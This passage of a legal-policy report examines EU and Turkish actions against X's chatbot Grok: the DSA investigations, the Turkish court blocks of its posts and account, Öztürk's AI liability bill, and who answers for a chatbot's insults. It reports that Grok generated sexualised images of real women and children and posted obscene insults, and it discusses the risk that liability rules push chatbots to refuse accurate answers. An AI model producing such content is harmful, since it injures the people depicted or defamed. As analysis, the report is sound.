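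It did so after a different scandal. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could have Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok generated millions of such images of women and girls within weeks, according to Euronews (2026). Vergnolle puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

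On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation also covers whether X had sent the Commission a special risk report before launching Grok's functions. The Commission also extended a case it had opened against X in December 2023 to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

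Gawkowski wrote on X the next day that the Commission had opened the investigation at Poland's request. That is doubtful if he meant his July letter. The Commission's announcement names the Irish regulator as its partner and does not mention Poland, and the images it focuses on appeared months after that letter. Poland may have made another request in January, but by then France had also reported Grok's images to its prosecutors and media regulator.

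Several proceedings against X have run side by side, and only some concern Grok:

| Proceeding | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| DSA case of December 2023, first part | Blue checkmarks, advertising transparency, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine in December 2025, which X is challenging in court |
| DSA case of December 2023, remaining part | Illegal content and recommendations | Extended in January 2026 to Grok-based recommendations |
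| DSA case of January 2026 | Grok's functions on X, including sexualised images | Outcome still awaited on 3 December 2026 |
| Irish privacy inquiry | Grok's sexualised images | Opened in February 2026 |

The €120 million fine on X, the first under the DSA, was for matters unrelated to anything Grok had posted, so it was not the penalty that Gawkowski wanted. The European Commission imposed it in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which closed part of an investigation that had begun 19 months before his letter. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the fine at the EU's General Court, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). Two months earlier, the Commission had approved a compliance plan from X, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. The plan was presumably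 meant to correct the breaches in the December decision. The Irish inquiry falls under privacy law, according to the Associated Press' *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (2026).

The Commission has never ruled on the posts of July 2025, and by early December 2026 it had fined nobody over Grok. The posts could still play a part in the open case, because Virkkunen said in January that the Commission was also analysing risks of Grok beyond the image feature. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. That omission looks hard to defend now that the Commission has fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million. According to Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, the Commission objected that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping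 instead of examining the risks of its own service.

Vergnolle worries that American pressure could weaken the Commission's resolve. The Commission still accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But those preliminary findings came 31 months after it opened proceedings against Meta. At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in August 2028, more than three years after Gawkowski's letter.

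## Later Turkish orders and the dispute over who answers for a chatbot's words

On 11 September 2025, two months after the July order, İFÖD's EngelliWeb project reported that a Turkish court had ordered Grok's entire X account, @grok, blocked under Article 8/A, again for national security and public order. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok’s X account over national security concerns* reported that internet providers had received the decision, but that the account was still accessible in Turkey on 12 September. As with single posts, enforcement depended on X, and the order was still unenforced in August 2026, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. X also took no action on a similar order against Ask Perplexity, the account of a rival chatbot.

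According to Nazli, Yaman Akdeniz wrote that Turkey had become the first country to block Grok's account. It would be more accurate to say that Turkey was the first to order a block. Neither the court's name nor its reasons have become public.

X's inaction is surprising, because it usually complies with Turkish requests and hid hundreds of human users' accounts in spring 2025. Self-interest probably doesn't fully explain it. Grok is the company's own product, but X also left up the account of Ask Perplexity, which belongs to a competitor.

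If X had complied, people in Turkey would have been unable to get public answers by tagging Grok, but Bianet pointed out that the chatbot built into X would have kept working. Users could still have asked it privately to swear at Erdoğan.

### Twelve posts about officials

Turkish courts have also blocked Grok posts that had nothing to do with swearing. Expression Interrupted found 12 of them in four cases, all blocked on national security and public order grounds. The Stockholm Center for Freedom lists the allegations, none of which the blocking orders settled:

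| Date of block | Posts | Subject of the allegations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 | A civil service job for a relative of Zafer Tarıkdaroğlu, a deputy family minister, without the required exam |
| December 2025 | 3 | Stock market manipulation involving Batuhan Mumcu, a deputy culture minister |
| March 2026 | 3 | An academic appointment to the pharmacy faculty at Recep Tayyip Erdoğan University |
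| August 2026 | 2 | Fake diplomas involving a university linked to the wife of Levent Uysal, a deputy from the Nationalist Movement Party (MHP), an ally of Erdoğan's party |

Hiding these posts may harm the public much more than hiding obscenities. If it is true that a deputy minister's relative skipped an exam, voters can use that to judge the government. The media scholar Ceren Sözeri said of these 12 posts that such restrictions make it harder to hold people in power to account.

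The officials have an argument, because Grok can state false things confidently and an invented accusation of fraud can do more damage to a person than an insult. But that is a reason for a court to examine whether the accusation is true, and Article 8/A does not require a judge to do so. It is also hard to see how a disputed appointment to a pharmacy faculty threatens national security. In December 2025 the court blocked the three Grok posts along with 177 news reports, so it seems to have treated the posts as further copies of a story it wanted off the internet.

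Twelve posts in 18 months is a tiny number for an account that gets hundreds of thousands of fact-check requests, even if Expression Interrupted missed some. But blocking posts works badly against a chatbot. A newspaper might not republish a story after a court has blocked it, whereas any user can ask Grok the same question again and get a new reply at a new address.

To close this gap, a government would have to stop Grok from answering the question. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that this could amount to preventive censorship. A judge can read a post before blocking it, and others can later dispute the decision. If xAI made Grok refuse questions about a deputy minister's relatives, there would be no text to examine, and the refusal would block accurate answers as well as false ones. No Turkish order of this kind has become public.

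### The account blocks of autumn 2026

Blocking whole X accounts, which was unusual in 2024, was routine by autumn 2026. bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) cites İFÖD's figures of orders against 1,270 accounts in September, 867 in October and 2,810 in November, when the average was more than 90 a day. The targets included journalists, LGBTI+ groups and people posting about the COP31 climate summit, a crisis in investment funds and the disappearance of children on a trip.

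The Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD) says the three-month total of 4,947 accounts exceeds everything it had recorded under Article 8/A in more than a decade. The comparison is not quite fair, because the new figure also includes orders under Article 8, which covers offences such as illegal gambling and obscenity. İFÖD had counted more than 4,800 accounts under Article 8/A alone from 2015 to 2025, so a modest number of gambling accounts in the new total would be enough to reverse the result.

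The Interior Ministry described a large part of the November activity as ordinary policing. It said on 23 November that five days of cybercrime operations had led to orders against 1,177 addresses. Even if all of these were X accounts, they would make up only about two fifths of that month's total. İFÖD says mass orders against political content were a major factor in the rest.

Twenty-one organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Article 19, urged X and other platforms on 12 October to resist the orders, according to the Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026). The government cited public safety.

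X was in a far better position to ignore an order against Grok than journalists were to resist orders against their accounts, because X owns Grok's account and receives the orders itself. İFÖD found that in 2025 BTK sent blocking decisions to X, which quickly hid the accounts but did not forward the decisions to their owners. A journalist may therefore have to challenge a ruling without having seen it.

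### Öztürk's bill

All of these orders deal with posts and accounts, and none settles who is to blame for the posts. Halil Öztürk, an MHP deputy on parliament's justice committee, has proposed a bill that would address this by amending the Penal Code, the internet law and three other laws. Its central clause, as translated in Yalçın's (2025) *Amendment Proposal Regarding AI Systems In Türkiye*, would treat any user who "directs an AI system to commit an act that constitutes a crime" under the Penal Code as the perpetrator. The penalty would rise by half for developers whose design or training of the system makes the offence possible.

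The bill would also:

- require the blocking or removal within six hours of AI content that violates personal rights, endangers public security or is a deepfake, with content providers and AI developers jointly responsible
- apply the Penal Code to social networks on which an AI system operates
- add ordinary insult, threats and crimes against humanity to the offences for which Article 8 allows blocking
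- require a permanent "Generated by AI" label on deepfakes, with fines of 500,000 to 5 million lira
- let BTK urgently block AI content that threatens public order or election security, with fines of up to 10 million lira, about €204,500.

Lawyers and news outlets disagree about when Öztürk submitted the bill. CBC Law's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill Of Law Is On The Agenda* (2025) gives 23 July 2025. Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim's *Artificial intelligence regulation submitted to Parliament* (2025) carries a news report, dated 3 September, that he had already submitted it. Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content* and Digital Policy Alert's *Turkiye* both give 7 November, and Yalçın gives 10 November.

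The bill's number, 2/3358, shows that November is the correct month. Parliament's official journal, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), records that bills 2/3365 to 2/3369 arrived on 12 November, so this one must have been registered only a few days earlier. The best date is therefore 7 November 2025.

The earlier dates probably refer to when the bill was drafted and announced. Öztürk's bills can have more than one date. The cover letter of an earlier one, *Türk Ceza Kanununda Değişiklik yapılmasına ilişkin Kanun Teklifi* (2024), is dated 1 November 2024, but parliament registered the bill on 19 November. If he signed the AI bill on 23 July, that was two weeks after the Ankara court ruled on Grok.

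The bill has not become law, as far as is known. CBC Law described it as under committee review in November 2025, Digital Policy Alert lists it as under deliberation, and no vote on it has become public. A later bill on labelling AI content, which deputies received on 5 December 2025, has not become law either, as far as is known. CMS's *Türkiye’s parliament receives first criminal regulation on AI-generated content* calls that later bill Turkey's first step towards criminal regulation in this area, although Öztürk's bill came four weeks earlier.

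In September 2026 Fatih Dönmez, who chairs parliament's AI research commission, was still making proposals. He called for a national AI security strategy and a new AI authority, and said the aim was to strengthen oversight without slowing technology, according to Son Dakika's *'Yapay zeka durdurulsun' tartışmalarına TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez* (2026).

Parliament has meanwhile tightened the internet law through a bill on social services. İFÖD reported that Utku Çakırözer, an opposition deputy, argued in the debate on 22 April 2026 that the bill widened powers the Constitutional Court had already annulled. That month's changes have overtaken parts of Öztürk's bill. The largest social networks now have only one hour for urgent Article 8/A decisions, compared with six in his bill, and the new fines based on turnover are far larger than his 10 million lira. His six-hour rule would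 matter mainly for violations of personal rights, which Article 8/A was never meant to cover.

### One insult and five possible culprits

Suppose a user tags Grok on X and asks it to insult Erdoğan. Grok posts an obscene reply, X hosts it, and a second user reposts it with approval. The table shows who would probably be liable:

| | Existing Turkish law | Öztürk's bill |
|---|---|---|
| User who asks | Probably liable for insulting the president | Liable as the perpetrator |
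| Grok | Not liable | Not liable |
| xAI's developers | Liable only if they foresaw such insults and accepted them | Heavier penalty if design or training made the insult possible |
| X | Must obey blocking orders; a company cannot be sentenced | Penal Code applies to X, but it is unclear how |
| User who reposts | Possibly liable | No change |

The legal position of someone who reposts a chatbot's insult is the most familiar. Turkish courts convicted Vedat Şorli for sharing pictures of Erdoğan that he had not made, though he later won at the European Court of Human Rights. Whether a person or software produced the original would make little difference to a Turkish court.

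X could argue that it only hosts what others post, since the internet law does not oblige a host to check content in advance. That argument works for the repost but is weak for Grok's reply, because the law makes whoever produces content and puts it online responsible for it, and the same business owned X and made Grok. The Penal Code allows criminal penalties only for human beings, so X or xAI as a company could face blocking, fines or claims for damages but not a conviction.

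There is an argument that nobody at all committed a crime in this example:

1. Insult requires intent.
2. The model produced the words, but it is not a legal person and cannot have intent in law.
3. The user had intent but did not write the words.
4. The developer did not foresee the words.
5. Therefore no one is guilty of the insult.

Turkish law requires intent for insult and has no offence of negligent insult. But a person need not have planned every word; under the Penal Code it is enough that they foresaw the result and went ahead anyway, though the penalty is then lower. In July 2025 many users went much further and asked Grok for profanity about a named politician.

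A court can convict people who use a model even though the model itself is not a legal person. Yılmaz Tunç, the justice minister at the time, took the view that a crime committed through AI remains a crime. His opinion mattered because prosecutions for insulting the president need the justice minister's permission. He was right that a tool does not excuse its user, but his principle presupposes a crime and does not help a prosecutor decide who committed it. Yurtsever (2025), in *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey*, notes that without a special law, lawyers tend to work by analogy and look at the user's prompt, the developer's design choices and the platform's moderation.

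The user's defence is strongest on the Penal Code's rule that judges may not extend offences by analogy. The Code punishes people who use "another" as an instrument to commit a crime, but that means another person, so applying this to Grok would require an analogy. A prosecutor would do better to argue that the user committed the insult directly, with Grok as the means. This argument works if the user asked for obscenities about Erdoğan and got them. It works less well if Grok added an unrequested insult to his mother, and hardly at all if the user only asked what Grok thought of him.

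The developers are harder to convict. Given the instructions xAI had written, its staff could have foreseen abuse in general, though not a particular sentence in Turkish. But xAI says it switched those instructions on by mistake, which would be negligence rather than intent. The case against its staff is somewhat stronger for the last hours of 8 July, when they knew something was wrong and left Grok running.

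So the argument fails in the ordinary case, where a user wants an insult and gets one, but holds when Grok insults someone unprompted through a fault nobody intended. In the latter case there may be no offender, which leaves blocking, civil damages and regulation of the company as remedies.

Öztürk's bill would help most where existing law already works fairly well. It would remove the doubt about whether a user can be the perpetrator when software writes the words. But the clause covers only crimes under the Penal Code, so it would not apply to a user who asked Grok to insult Atatürk, which is an offence under a separate law. Adding ordinary insult to Article 8 would not clearly help with insults to the president, because insulting the president is a separate offence.

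The rule on developers is the bill's weakest part. It increases a developer's penalty by half but creates no offence, so it has no effect unless the developer is already guilty of one. If an engineer were somehow guilty of publicly insulting the president, the maximum sentence would rise from four years and eight months to seven years. Yalçın adds that the bill doesn't define a developer. xAI trains the model, but another company could build a chatbot on it and write the instructions that lead to the offending output.

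The clause still has a reasonable idea behind it, because punishing only the user would give companies little reason to build chatbots that refuse. But threatening engineers with prison for anything users might make a model write would encourage them to block any mention of Turkish politicians, including accurate answers about corruption. Requiring companies to test for foreseeable abuse, backed by fines on the company, would put pressure on the people able to prevent it, with less harm to lawful speech.

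### Blocking posts, the account or the whole tool

For Yurtsever, the advantage of blocking is that it works across borders, because a Turkish court does not have to find an engineer in California or collect a fine from a foreign company. The harm to lawful speech depends on how much the court blocks.

Blocking single posts leaves the rest of Grok available. It does the least harm when the posts are pure abuse, and more when they contain allegations about officials. In both cases it does nothing about Grok's later replies, and people can get around the block with virtual private networks, which according to Nazli are widely used in Turkey.

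A block on the @grok account would stop new public insults from reaching most users in Turkey, but it would also hide every fact check, translation and harmless joke Grok posts. That is disproportionate here because the abuse lasted about a day and xAI had fixed the fault two months before the September order.

Indonesia went further in January 2026 and temporarily blocked all of Grok over sexualised images, Nangoy reported. Malaysia blocked Grok the same month. Such a block also covers private use, and everyone who uses the chatbot for work or study loses access.

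The case for a block was much stronger there than it would have been in Turkey. A fake sexual image of a real woman can harm her even if its maker never posts it publicly, so hiding posts or the @grok account would have left much of the danger in place. An insult to a president does its damage, if any, by reaching an audience. Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026) similarly distinguishes action against Grok's sexualised deepfakes from Iran's internet blackout, and uses the word "censorship" only for the blackout. Even so, blocking a chatbot that makes such images is not always justified, since a government could demand that the company disable only the image feature.
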